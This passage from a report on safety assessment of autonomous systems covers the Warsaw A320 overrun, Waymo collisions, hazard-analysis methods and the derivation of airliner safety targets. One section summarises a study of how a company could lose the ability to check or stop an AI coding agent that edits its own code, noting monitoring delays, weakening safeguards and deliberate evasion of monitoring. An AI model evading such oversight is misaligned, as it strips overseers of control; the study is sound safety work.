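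Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, worked out why the aircraft took so long to meet these conditions. When the nose wheel touched at an airspeed of 149 knots, the wings were still carrying 49.5 of the aircraft's 58.8 tonnes, which left only 9.3 tonnes on the wheels. The two main legs needed 12.6 tonnes between them. To put that much weight on them, even with its wings level, the aircraft would have had to slow to about 143 knots, which would have taken about four seconds.

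The runway was also under about 3 millimetres of water, and some of the tyres were worn. With so little weight on them, the tyres aquaplaned, riding on the water instead of gripping the runway. This kept the wheels from spinning fast enough to enable the spoilers or the brakes.

The spoilers would have pressed the wheels firmly onto the runway, but they couldn't open until the wheels were already pressed down or spinning. This circularity causes no trouble at normal landing speeds, but at Warsaw it lasted nine seconds, during which the aircraft used up 755 metres of runway.

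### Whether the design was flawed

Harper concluded that the braking system had no design flaw. He argued that the system's delay in braking was correct, because braking with the weight unevenly distributed could have sent the aircraft off the side of the runway, which at high speed is as dangerous as running off the end. The pilots could also have taken off again and made a second attempt. In his view, the main cause was that air traffic control had misinformed the pilots about the wind.

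Parts of this account conflict with the official report. Harper wrote that the wheel brakes would not work until the aircraft's weight was evenly distributed, but they actually required the wheels to be spinning. The Main Commission put most of the blame on the crew's decisions, and found that the crew had good reason to abandon the landing and could still have done so. It added that the aircraft's design had limited the crew's ability to brake and that the operating manual gave too little information about the extra runway a faster landing needs. Harper acknowledged that he was relying partly on his memory of media reports and invited corrections.

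If the system includes the pilots, the accident is therefore a poor example of harm without a wrong decision. Harper's case is stronger if the system is only the braking logic, which did what its designers intended. Even then, the intended behaviour could have been a mistake.

Leyman built a model of the landing to find out what would have happened under other conditions. Its results are distances from the start of the runway to a complete stop:

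| If this had been different | The aircraft would have stopped after |
| --- | --- |
| No braking delay, with all else unchanged | 2,745 m |
| Airspeed at 50 feet only 20 knots above normal | 2,700 m |
| No braking delay and no aquaplaning | 2,510 m |
| Airspeed and tailwind within the limits in Lufthansa's manual, wings level | 2,225 m |

He gives the available distance as 2,830 metres, so any of these changes would have kept the aircraft on the runway. To remove the delay, he assumes that braking could begin once the nose wheel and one main leg were on the ground, as it does on the larger Airbus A330 and A340.

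In his discussion, Leyman attributes a stopping distance of 2,510 metres to this change of logic, but in his table that figure also assumes no aquaplaning. With the new logic alone, the distance is 2,745 metres, which leaves only 85 metres to spare, or 55 if the runway was 2,800 metres long, as the official report states. Leyman estimated some of the aircraft's characteristics from experience, so his model isn't precise enough to show whether the aircraft would have stopped on the runway. Prompt braking would certainly have made it much slower by the runway's end, and might have stopped it in time.

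Leyman calculates that the logic would work as long as the approach speed was no more than 23 knots above normal. Lufthansa's manual allowed pilots to add up to 20 knots, which left a margin of only 3 knots in winds that might reach 30. Leyman considers this insufficient. Airbus's own manual allowed 15 knots, which left a more reasonable margin of 8. At Warsaw the aircraft was 29 knots above normal, 6 knots over the limit Leyman calculated.

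Leyman also criticises the crew. On the approach, their instruments showed a tailwind of about 25 knots, while the tower reported a headwind. If they believed the tower, they should have expected the change to a headwind to increase their airspeed, so they didn't need the extra speed. If they didn't, they were about to land with a tailwind two and a half times the limit. He thinks the best advice on windshear in their manual was "AVOID, AVOID, AVOID".

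He declines to single out one cause. Höhl and Ladkin (1997) reach a similar view using a more formal method, Why-Because Analysis. They work backwards from the accident through the events and conditions that led to it. For each possible cause, they apply the test set out in *An Example of Why-Because Analysis*. They ask whether the effect would still have occurred if the possible cause had not occurred and everything else had stayed the same. If the answer is no, it was a necessary causal factor.

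Höhl and Ladkin trace the accident to 16 original causes, some of them tentative. These include the braking logic, the storm front, the water on the runway, the crew's handling of the approach, and the difference between how the braking system worked and how the crew expected it to work. They think the many commentators who treated the braking logic as the main cause were probably wrong.

They fault the official report for leaving two of these causes, the condition of the runway surface and the embankment, out of its conclusions. Without the embankment, the aircraft might have slowed down on open ground with no deaths. The investigators recommended only that Poland's aeronautical guide describe the embankment.

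Being a cause does not make the braking logic a flaw, since the storm front was a cause too. To show that it was flawed, a critic has to identify a better design that the engineers could reasonably have chosen. Leyman's comparison with the A330 and A340 is some evidence that such a design existed. Harper's defence doesn't rule this out, because he shows only that braking earlier is also dangerous, not that it is at least as dangerous as braking late.

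Whether a load of 6.3 tonnes on each landing gear leg is a good sign that an aircraft has landed depends on wings, water and tyres, so in Harper's terms it is a question for natural science.

### Who sets the bound

The main objection to Harper's limit is that engineers choose how large a disturbance their system can tolerate. In the lane-keeping example, steering that removed three quarters of the offset each second would raise the bound from 0.4 to 0.6 metres (0.8 − 0.25 × 0.8), though passengers might find it jerky. The same wind would then exceed the bound less often.

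This is roughly what happened to the A320. An August 1996 order from the French aviation authority, DGAC's *Activation of the spoiler function "phased lift dumping" (PLD)* (1996), gave operators of A320s and A321s without the function 12 months to activate it, to reduce the possible delay in braking after landings in strong crosswinds or on contaminated runways. Leyman had heard informally that Airbus was introducing logic to remove part of the wings' lift immediately on touchdown while leaving enough for the pilots to abandon the landing safely. If this was the same function, it largely answers Harper's defence of the old logic, because the aircraft can settle onto its wheels sooner and the crew can still take off again.

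Airlines could change the risk without modifying the aircraft. Lufthansa would have widened its margin from 3 knots to 8 by adopting Airbus's limit of 15 knots. Leyman understood that it had instead recommended less than full flap in extreme weather, as a temporary fix. An airport could lower the chance of harm by clearing the ground beyond the runway.

Such changes also alter the result of the 10% rule. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 more knots of margin make landings that exceed the bound ten times rarer. In the earlier example, the environmental rate would fall from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ per landing, and internal failures, also at 10⁻⁸, would make up half the total. Reducing them to 10⁻⁹ would now lower the total by 45% instead of 8%. An engineering team that had stopped reducing internal failures at 10⁻⁸ because the environment dominated the risk would have to resume that work.

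Designers can't raise the bound indefinitely, because protecting against one disturbance often increases another danger. Suppose engineers consider three rules for opening the spoilers. Per 100 million landings, the strictest rule leads to 10 accidents from late braking and 1 from spoilers that open too early. A looser rule leads to 3 and 2, and the loosest to 1 and 12. The totals are 11, 5 and 13, so even the best of these rules leads to 5 accidents. A new mechanism, such as one that opens the spoilers in stages, might do better than all three.

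Harper's limit therefore applies to a given design, used in a given way. For that design and use, he is right that more reliable decisions can't remove the environmental part of the risk. But a different design or use could change the limit, so a manufacturer can't cite it to excuse an accident rate. An assessor should ask why the limit is where it is, what changing it would require and which other dangers would increase.

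The objection also affects what counts as a reasonable decision. Harper judges the braking system by what it did after touchdown. Before that, the crew had chosen their approach speed and continued despite the tailwind, which helped determine how hard it would be to stop the aircraft. A system that controls its own speed and route makes these earlier choices as well as responding to emergencies. It can respond perfectly to an emergency it could have avoided a minute earlier, so an assessment has to cover both. Operating limits, such as a maximum tailwind or a car's operational design domain (the conditions in which it is designed to work), settle some of the earlier choices in advance.

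The crew at Warsaw never worked out whether the runway was long enough for their higher speed. Runway warnings help pilots make this judgement. Airbus' *Flight Ops* describes a system for preventing runway overruns, which the company introduced on the A380 in 2009 and has since extended to the A320 family and other models. Several mandates now require aircraft delivered from 2026 to have a system that alerts crews to a possible overrun.

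### A child in the road

Self-driving cars are sometimes harmed in crashes that no decision by the car could plausibly have prevented. In June 2026, a Waymo car was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, when an SUV approached from behind at high speed, crossed two lanes and hit it. The SUV's driver was taken to hospital with serious injuries. This is Waymo's own account, from the crash report in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Better driving software would hardly have changed the outcome, because the car was correctly stopped at the light.

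A collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 is harder to classify. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records that the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, within two blocks of an elementary school during drop-off. Other children, a crossing guard and several more double-parked vehicles were nearby. The Waymo had no safety operator on board. The child reported minor injuries.

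Waymo reports in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the child as soon as they began to emerge and braked hard, slowing from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit them. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. A moving car's energy grows with the square of its speed, so at 6 miles per hour it has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14.

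If these figures are right, the car did very well from the moment the child appeared. But Waymo compared it with a human driver in the same situation, presumably with the same starting speed. A careful driver might have passed a row of double-parked cars outside a school more slowly.

A rough calculation suggests that the car could have avoided the collision if it had been going little more than one mile per hour slower when it began to brake. Braking at a given rate over a given distance always reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, here 17² − 6² = 253. The square root of 253 is 15.9, so a car that started at just under 16 miles per hour and braked equally hard over the same distance would have stopped before it reached the child. Waymo's speeds are approximate, and a slower car would also have reached that spot a little later, when the child might have been somewhere else.

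In Harper's terms, the disturbance was a child appearing a few metres ahead, and the car's speed set the bound on the disturbances it could cope with. Nothing in the environment required the car to drive at 17 miles per hour. At 12 miles per hour, it would need only about half the braking distance, so it could cope with a child who appeared much closer.

NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It expects to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools, including whether they keep to posted speed limits. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is conducting its own investigation into the probable cause.

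Even a car that kept to the speed limit could have been going too fast for that street at that hour. A car that crawled past every parked vehicle would rarely hurt anyone, but it would hold up traffic and few people would want to ride in it. Waymo has to choose a speed between these extremes, and that choice affects how many of the children who run into the road its cars will hit.

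## Finding hazards in an open environment

Waymo can weigh how fast its cars should pass a school because everyone knows that children run into roads. Engineers can't plan for a disturbance that nobody has thought of, so an assessment is only as good as the list of hazards it starts from. For a blade under a cover, a few experienced people can draw up a good list in a day. It is harder to list the hazards for a robot that works among the public, because most of the things it might encounter have nothing to do with its job.

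### Starting from functions and parts

Conventional hazard analysis starts from a description of the system. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) describes two common versions. Aircraft engineers take each function in the specification and suppose that it fails to operate, operates when it shouldn't, or operates wrongly. They work out the consequences separately for each phase of flight, since a failure that is harmless in cruise may be fatal on landing. Chemical engineers apply HAZOP's guide-words to whatever crosses the system's boundary, such as liquid flowing through a pipe.

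Dogramadzi and colleagues argue that both versions lead to the same hazards, because a fault inside a system can't hurt anyone unless it changes what the system does to the outside world. This holds when the harm starts with a defect, but a robot can also work exactly as specified and still roll into a hole that the specification doesn't mention.

Engineers have adapted HAZOP for software. SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), a version from the University of York, has six guide-words: omission, commission (doing something unintended), early, late, coarse (an impossible value) and subtle (a plausible but wrong value). *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes applying SHARD to a breast-screening robot and adapting a guide-word to cover the robot starting to move or speak without a command or any reason in its surroundings. It also warns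 that the analysis can lose much of its value if the finished product differs from the design or from the analysts' understanding of the design. Such differences are hard to avoid with a learned system, because the design doesn't show what the system has learned.

### The robot waiter

Dogramadzi, Chris Harper and their colleagues tried SHARD on a design for a robot waiter at Bristol Robotics Laboratory. The robot would wait until a customer called it, take an order, fetch one drink from the bar and deliver it. Over six sessions between April and June 2011, the team split this job into tasks and applied the guide-words to only some of them, because a complete analysis would have taken too long.

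For "pick up drink", they found that the arm might drive into the bar top, or the cup might slip or spin in the gripper. They then wrote requirements for proximity sensors on the arm and a gripper that would hold the cup still, perhaps with four fingers.

These results were useful, but the discussion kept drifting away from the guide-words. For example, the team couldn't say how bad it would be for the robot to cross the room too fast without knowing what was in the way, because it might knock over a chair or injure a child. No guide-word prompted anyone to list what might be in the room. The analysis included only the outside things that the job already involved, such as drinks, the bar and customers.

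Harper and Caleb-Solly (2021), in *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, give examples of what such a list leaves out: a child who isn't ordering anything, a guide dog, and a hole in the floor. Meeting any of these is a non-mission interaction, an encounter with something outside the system's task that the system must still handle safely.

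Factories and driverless railways mostly avoid such encounters by keeping people and stray objects out, or by having someone supervise. Dogramadzi and colleagues suggest that this separates automatic machines from autonomous ones. A robot waiter in a café has neither a fence nor a supervisor, and they think non-mission interactions may account for most of what it must be able to do. On this view, how much autonomy a machine needs depends partly on where it works, and the same robot would need much less in an empty, fenced room.

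The team found the same gap in earlier research. One published analysis of a robot that helps people stand up and walk, and can drive itself across a room to them, recorded no hazards from anything unrelated to that task. Guiochet, who had worked on that analysis, applies guide-words to diagrams of a robot's tasks and its interactions with people in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016). Robot manufacturers now use this method. It should help them examine the interactions in the diagrams thoroughly, but if the diagrams leave out the guide dog, they cannot apply the guide-words to it.

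### Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis

The Bristol team's solution was to start from the surroundings. In Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis (ESHA), the guide-words describe things a robot might meet, classified by how its sensors would perceive them. The examples below come from a list for a robot that guides elderly people around a care home:

| Group | Guide-words | Examples in a care home |
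| --- | --- | --- |
| Environmental features | Areas, surfaces, terrain features, ambient conditions, other | Corridors, polished tiles, full-height mirrors, fire sprinklers |
| Obstacles and simple objects | Point, linear, surface, volumetric | Noisy vacuum cleaners, edges of holes, spilt detergent, trolleys |
| Agents | Automatic systems, other robots, animals, humans | Robot pets, guide dogs, children playing with the robot |

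The child, the guide dog and the hole all appear, although none of them has anything to do with guiding residents.

Analysts first list whatever they can find under each guide-word, ideally by visiting the place where the robot will work. In a table, they record what the robot should normally do about each item, how that could go wrong, and what harm would follow. For example, a wheeled robot should keep away from a staircase, but it might fail to detect the stairs, fall down them and hit someone.

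The last column lists safety measures. The best ones, such as a gate at the top of the stairs, remove or limit the danger without relying on the robot to act. Active safeguards, such as a sensor that points at the floor, are second best, and instructions to users are third. Harper and Caleb-Solly add that each hazard can also become a test scenario, and that developers can use the table to find situations missing from a learned system's training data.

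The first trial with people outside the team was a workshop in September 2011. In under two hours, four participants found several new hazards for the waiter, including spilt liquid, broken glass and doorsteps. They needed guidance from the researchers and ignored one column of the table.

Participants also analysed a search-and-rescue robot. To stop it driving over a ledge, they suggested sensors high on its body and hooks at the back that could grab the ground. But none of the researchers had enough experience of rescue work to judge the list of hazards. The most extensive trial was the care-home study, a 2012 master's project. The student drew up the list by brainstorming, without surveying a care home.

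Participants in these and later workshops were generally positive, but most were robotics researchers and students. The team did not measure how many hazards ESHA added to those found by other methods, or compare its lists with accidents in service. The trials show that people can use the method and that it makes them think of new things, but not how much they still miss.

In 2014 the team argued that its main categories were logically complete, because everything in an environment is either background or an object. Harper and Caleb-Solly later conceded that nobody had derived the guide-words from first principles and that the guide-words lack "any objective proof of completeness". Completeness matters because the team designed ESHA to help manufacturers show that they have reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable, as UK law requires. Harper and Caleb-Solly are trying to base the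 guide-words on a formal ontology, a rigorous classification of the kinds of things that exist.

Proving that a set of categories is complete would not show that it is useful. The categories "teapots" and "everything else" cover everything, but they would not help anyone find a hazard. A good set makes people think of particular things, and only trials can show whether a given set does this. The category "animals" may remind an analyst of dogs, but the analyst has to know already that a startled guide dog also endangers the person holding its harness.

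Harper and Caleb-Solly expect gaps to remain once they apply the ontology to real places. Engineers might list every component of a road, such as bends and junctions, but not every road that someone could build from them. With the ontology, analysts would at least know where the gaps are.

Hazards can also arise from combinations of things, such as a child and a wet floor. A café with 80 things worth listing has 3,160 pairs, and analysing them at five minutes each would take more than 260 hours. Dogramadzi and colleagues accept that the work becomes prohibitively expensive as robots take on more tasks in more places. They suggest that sophisticated robots will have to recognise new features and assess the dangers themselves, perhaps by learning. Engineers would then need evidence that the robot does this well, which again requires assuring a learned system.

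### Three other methods applied to the waiter

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers take a detailed design, imagine each part failing in each way it can, and trace the effects. Dogramadzi and colleagues describe its use on the rescue robot's remote-controlled driving. The analysis included a broken camera, delayed commands and a "paradox", in which the operator sends the robot somewhere that its obstacle avoidance won't let it go. The researchers then drew fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to combinations of causes. They had trouble putting numbers on the trees because failure rates for software and human error are hard to find.

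Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the losses that people want to prevent. Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to an accident under worst-case conditions in the environment (Dobbe, 2022, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*). Analysts diagram who or what controls what, showing commands going one way and feedback the other. For each command, they work out when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to continue it for the wrong length of time. Then they look for reasons a controller might do that, which often include a mismatch between its model of the situation and reality.

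Suppose the waiter's only proximity sensor is at table height, and a toddler is sitting on the café floor. The methods would lead analysts to different hazards:

| Method | Starting point | Typical question | Hazard they could find |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FMEA | Parts in the design | What if the sensor stops working? | The robot hits someone because a part is broken |
| SHARD | Tasks and flows of data | What if the command to stop comes late? | The robot reaches a customer's table and stops too late |
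| STPA | Losses and a control diagram | When would it be dangerous to drive to table 4? | The robot drives on because its map wrongly shows a clear path |
| ESHA | A survey of the café | What might the robot meet here? | A toddler is on the floor, below the sensor's view |

Analysts using FMEA would probably miss the toddler, because the sensor isn't broken. Those using STPA could find the problem by working out why the map might be wrong, but they would still have to think of a toddler sitting on the floor, because the control diagram doesn't show that. Analysts using ESHA are more likely to list the toddler, while STPA is better for working out how a fully working robot could fail to respond. Dogramadzi and colleagues thought Leveson's approach might help to find non-mission interactions, but had not yet tried it.

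A fatal accident in 2016 shows why analysts need to consider more than component failures. A Tesla Model S was driving on Autopilot near Williston, Florida, when a tractor-trailer crossed the highway in front of it. The car did not brake, and its driver died. As Dobbe recounts, the NTSB concluded that the system could not identify a crossing truck and that its developers had not designed it to. Even a complete list of component failures would have omitted this hazard, whereas STPA would have required analysts to consider what happens if the car does not brake for something in its path.

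Khlaaf objects to applying hardware methods such as FMEA and fault trees to AI. These methods suit parts with clear functions that fail randomly at measured rates. AI failures are systematic, so she considers it infeasible to measure them this way, and thinks trying to do so distracts engineers from the design problems that cause the failures. FMEA also doesn't cover harm that emerges from interactions between parts. She suspects that the name "software FMEA" has misled AI developers, since it usually refers to low-level programmable controllers. She recommends starting from system-level frameworks such as the US military standard MIL-STD-882E.

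Khlaaf's objection to FMEA is convincing for the learned part of a system. A trained network has no list of parts with separate functions, so an analyst can't examine it part by part. The objection doesn't apply to a robot's brakes and cameras, and Khlaaf accepts FMEA for components as long as a broader analysis covers the whole system. The rescue robot's "paradox" also shows that an FMEA table can include an interaction between a person and software, if somebody thinks to add it.

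### Comparing the methods in practice

Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, compared four methods with people from the Australian mining industry. Automation has introduced new hazards into mines. In 2015, for example, a driverless haul truck and a water cart collided, and the water cart's driver suffered minor injuries.

Two of the methods were STPA and FMECA. FMECA is a form of FMEA that also ranks how critical each failure is. The third, HAZID, is a loosely structured discussion of what could go wrong. The fourth, SAfER (Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience), focuses on how people decide what to do, for example by following the procedure, copying a colleague or guessing in a panic.

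The researchers held three one-day workshops in 2021, on driverless haulage, automated underground mining and a remotely controlled coal plant. Eight or nine industry participants attended each one and spent about 75 minutes on each method. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| Method | Ease of learning | Overall effectiveness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HAZID | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | 3.63 | 3.70 |
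| STPA | 3.25 | 3.83 |
| SAfER | 3.50 | 3.96 |

SAfER scored highest for effectiveness, but only 0.26 points above the lowest-rated method. None of the workshops completed a SAfER analysis, so participants rated a method they had only partly seen. They also used the methods in the same order every time, with HAZID first and STPA last, so tiredness or practice could account for differences this small. The researchers did not collect the final surveys from the haulage workshop.

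A bigger limitation is that the ratings are opinions about effectiveness, and people rating a method can't account for hazards they missed while using it. Hassall and colleagues also examined the workshops' results. They report that each method identified similar information, though STPA's diagram helped clarify interactions and SAfER gave new insights into what operators need to notice. They recommend combining parts of several methods.

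They also screened more than 600 papers from other industries, kept 20, and found the comparisons between traditional and newer methods inconclusive. A better test would be to have several separate teams apply each method to the same system, then compare their lists of hazards with the accidents and near misses of the following years.

### Operational design domains

Developers can shorten the list of hazards by narrowing a system's operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which they intend it to work properly. For a self-driving car, these might be highways in clear weather. Analysts then don't have to show that the car can handle city streets or snow. Waymo narrowed its cars' ODD when it tightened its weather restrictions and stopped the cars from using freeways.

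A stated domain can still contain an unlimited variety of things. For example, limiting a robot to "cafés with level floors" excludes staircases but not guide dogs. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) list the difficulty of describing the domain completely enough as one source of uncertainty about safety. Without such a description, developers can't tell whether their training and test data cover the domain.

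Someone also has to keep the system inside its domain. The NTSB found that Tesla's design let drivers use Autopilot in ways that the company's guidance and warnings ruled out. Written limits like these make the hazard analysis easier but don't make the car safer.

Khlaaf extends the idea from cars to AI in general, including models that write, answer questions and produce images. Her version has five categories: the application, the people involved, how harm could arise or spread (such as through training data or a user interface), protected characteristics such as age or disability, and assets such as data and money. Analysts must go through all five, including those that don't look risky.

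Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise patients' notes. The application is healthcare, and the people include the patients as well as the doctors who read the summaries. Analysts who consider language as a protected characteristic might think of patients who speak little English, whose notes may be shorter and easier to misread. Testing the model on typical notes might not reveal this hazard.

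A general-purpose model has no bounded use. People may ask the same model for medical advice, computer code or a wedding speech. Khlaaf concludes that the model's overall risk is therefore intractable to evaluate, and that each intended use needs its own assessment. She points out that aviation authorities certify a particular design of aircraft against particular requirements, and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general.

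This works for the hospital, which can restrict the software to summarising notes and check that staff use it that way. It doesn't work as well for a developer who sells access to the public. The developer can't assess every use in advance, and the customers who choose the uses often know little about how the developer built the model. An assessment of the hospital's use also doesn't cover a doctor asking the same model about a rash at home. Burton and McDermid avoid the problem by limiting their proposals to machine learning for specific tasks in a well-defined context.

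### Known and unknown unsafe scenarios

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, from causes such as the limits of a sensor or foreseeable misuse by a driver. It uses the term "triggering condition" for a circumstance that exposes a weakness in the system, such as low sun that dazzles a camera.

The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers must improve the system or restrict where it operates to address known hazardous scenarios, and must keep searching for unknown ones through analysis, testing and driving. The shadow on the road in the American demonstration was an unknown triggering condition until the car swerved, after which engineers could test other shadows and look for a remedy.

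At some point developers have to stop searching and argue that the remaining unknown conditions are sufficiently unlikely to cause harm. Burton and McDermid criticise the standard for giving no guidance on how to set a numerical criterion for that likelihood. They think some unknown conditions will inevitably remain in complex systems, especially conditions that involve unusual combinations of circumstances.

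They therefore want engineers to build resilient systems, which can absorb events nobody foresaw. A waiter that slows down whenever it can't classify something ahead would be partly resilient. It could cope with a peacock in the café even if no analyst had imagined one. But it would still hit the toddler, because it can't respond to something it doesn't detect.

### An AI coding agent inside its developer's company

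For some AI systems, the environment is mostly an organisation. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a generic company that lets an advanced AI agent change its own internal code. They looked for ways people could lose the ability to check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They based the details on AI companies' public documents, enacted regulation and research.

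They chose STPA and two other methods over FMEA and fault trees, which trace accidents to failures of individual parts, and over HAZOP, which assumes a process with well-defined steps and a clear intention behind each one.

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis is a way of checking an early description of a system for gaps. Researchers applied it to companies' published safety frameworks and found about 50 points that were missing or needed checking. For example, the documents named someone who could expand the agent's use but nobody with the authority to reduce it. The companies may have such a person but not mention them in the documents.

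The STPA diagram had three controllers: the safety staff, the software engineers and the agent itself. One danger was that the safety staff would shut the agent down too late because a warning was delayed or the company's decision procedure was slow. The public documents suggested a monitoring delay of 30 minutes, during which an agent that acted every ten seconds would take 180 actions.

The last method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is used to find harm that builds up from ordinary variation when every control works as intended. In one of the four patterns that Carlucci and colleagues found, reviewers read the agent's explanation together with its code, and may then check whether the code does what the agent says without asking whether it should. In another, several safeguards can weaken together as staff grant exceptions and switch off alarms that never seem to find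 anything. If three independent checks each miss 10% of problems, one problem in 1,000 gets past all three. If each check's miss rate rises to 20%, eight in 1,000 get past, although no single change looks alarming.

Testing the model alone would not reveal these hazards because they depend on how people work with it. But Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that any of them occurs in a real company, and they declined to rank them without operational data. FRAM also assumes that everyone is doing their best, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades monitoring. The researchers add that other analysts would plausibly have drawn different diagrams and found different hazards, which they consider normal for this kind of method.

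### What a missing hazard does to the total

Differences between analysts matter a great deal when engineers add up the risks on a list. Suppose the owner of the robot waiter will tolerate 10⁻⁵ injuries per hour of operation, and the analysts have found three hazards:

| Hazard | Injuries per hour |
| --- | --- |
| Collision with a customer | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Spilt hot drink | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Robot topples over | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
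| Total | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |

The calculated total is comfortably within the limit, but it omits children because nobody thought of them. If a child runs into the robot's path once in 50 hours, and the robot injures one in 1,000 of these children, that adds 1/50 × 1/1,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ injuries per hour. The true total is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, more than four times the calculated figure and well over the limit. A thousand robots working ten hours a day would injure someone about every four days, instead of the calculated 17.

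Further work that halved the risk from each of the three listed hazards would halve the calculated risk but cut the true risk by only about 12%.

Harper and Caleb-Solly point out that missing a hazard also distorts the requirements engineers set for the hazards they did find. If the owner divides a limit of 10⁻⁵ injuries per hour equally among three hazards, each may cause 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour. If there is a fourth hazard they missed, each should get only 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, so the engineers would have designed all three safeguards to too low a standard.

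If the list omits a hazard, the total estimated risk can only be too low, because no hazard has a negative risk. So even if every figure on the list is correct, the sum is only a lower limit on the risk. Showing that the robot is safe requires an upper limit.

Engineers can roughly estimate how many hazards they have missed by having two teams search separately and comparing their lists. Suppose the first team finds 40 hazards and the second finds 30, of which 24 are on both lists. The first team found 80% of the second team's hazards, so its 40 may be about 80% of all the hazards, which suggests a total of 50. Together the teams found 46, leaving about four. This estimate assumes that a hazard one team misses is no harder than any other for the second team to find. If both teams consist of roboticists who have never worked in a café, they will probably overlook the same hazards, and the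 estimate will be too low.

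## Numerical safety targets and the assumption of a human in control

After adding up the listed risks, an assessor needs a limit to compare the total with. The limit for the robot waiter was invented, but airliner designers work to a real one. A catastrophic system failure, usually meaning the loss of the aircraft and several deaths, should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Harper traced this figure to accident statistics and argued that it is based on the assumption that a pilot is flying the aircraft.

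### Where one in a billion comes from

Harper took the derivation from JAA's *System Design and Analysis*, guidance from the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), a group of European regulators. Historically, there had been about one serious accident per million flight hours, and problems with the aircraft's systems had caused about 10% of these. It seemed reasonable that systems in new designs should not cause accidents more often than that, so their total should be at most

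10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ accidents per flight hour

But nobody could tell whether a design met this limit without analysing all its systems together. The JAA therefore assumed, "arbitrarily" in its own word, that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that would prevent it from flying on and landing safely. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all the cockpit displays, whatever combination of broken parts produces it. Dividing the total equally gives each condition

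10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The starting figure is less certain than this suggests. According to the trade magazine Vertical, the accident rate in the 1970s was roughly four per million hours, which would put the systems' share at 4 × 10⁻⁷, and regulators chose 10⁻⁷ to improve on that. On the JAA's account, a target of 10⁻⁷ only keeps safety from getting worse.

If 1,000 airliners of one type each fly 60,000 hours, they fly 60 million hours in total. A failure condition that occurs at the target rate of once in a billion hours then has about a 6% chance of ever occurring in that fleet. If all 100 conditions occurred at that rate, the fleet would have six accidents on average.

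### Harper's objection

The derivation separates accidents caused by systems from all others, which Harper attributes to human error, natural events such as severe weather, and other factors. If an aircraft flies into a hillside because the pilot misjudged its height, the accident counts among the 90% not caused by systems.

He infers that, under this argument, the pilots are responsible for every interaction between the aircraft and its environment, and the systems only have to carry the pilots' commands faithfully to the control surfaces and engines. That was a fair description of aircraft when the argument came into use, because most controls were mechanical linkages driving hydraulic machinery.

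Computers can now generate commands themselves, so a system can make mistakes that once only a pilot or an air traffic controller could make. If a machine decides how high to fly, misjudging the height becomes a system failure. That error moves from the 90% into the 10%, so the 10% figure no longer holds for that aircraft. Harper concludes that regulators may need to reconsider the argument, though he doesn't propose another number.

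He overstates one point, because the analysis already covered some automation and some of the environment. In its guidance at the time, the JAA told engineers to examine how a normally working system responds to abnormal external conditions, and it recognised that flight management systems could fail catastrophically. His objection does hold for the accident statistics on which the target was based, which came from aircraft with pilots.

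### Other shares and other counts

The calculation has three inputs:

target for each condition = accepted accident rate × systems' share / number of conditions

The first row shows the traditional values, and the others are illustrations:

| Accepted accidents per hour | Systems' share | Failure conditions | Target for each, per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 100 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 80% | 100 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
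| 10⁻⁶ | 80% | 1,000 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 80% | 1,000 | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ |

If the system takes over most of the pilot's work and the number of conditions stays at 100, the target becomes eight times looser, because accidents that pilots used to cause are now attributed to the system. But a system that does more can also fail in more ways, and with 800 conditions the target is 10⁻⁹ again.

Nobody knows the right number of failure conditions for a system that makes decisions. Engineers could treat "fails to see an obstacle" as one condition, or list cranes, birds, balloons and power lines separately. Splitting one condition into ten makes the target for each ten times stricter without changing the aircraft. For a conventional aircraft, analysts can at least start from the list of functions that can fail.

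The share is also hard to choose because it leaves out the accidents that pilots prevented. Suppose crews rescue the aircraft from nine out of ten dangerous system failures. The recorded 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour then come from 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Without a crew or anything else to make the rescues, the same systems would cause ten times as many accidents. Designers would have to make the failures rarer or build something that handles them as well as a crew does.

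The looser target is also hard to reconcile with the requirement that catastrophic failures be "extremely improbable", which means that nobody expects one during the whole life of all aircraft of that type. At 8 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, a single condition has a 38% chance of occurring in the fleet of 1,000 airliners, which few people would call unexpected.

### The reply from the FAA

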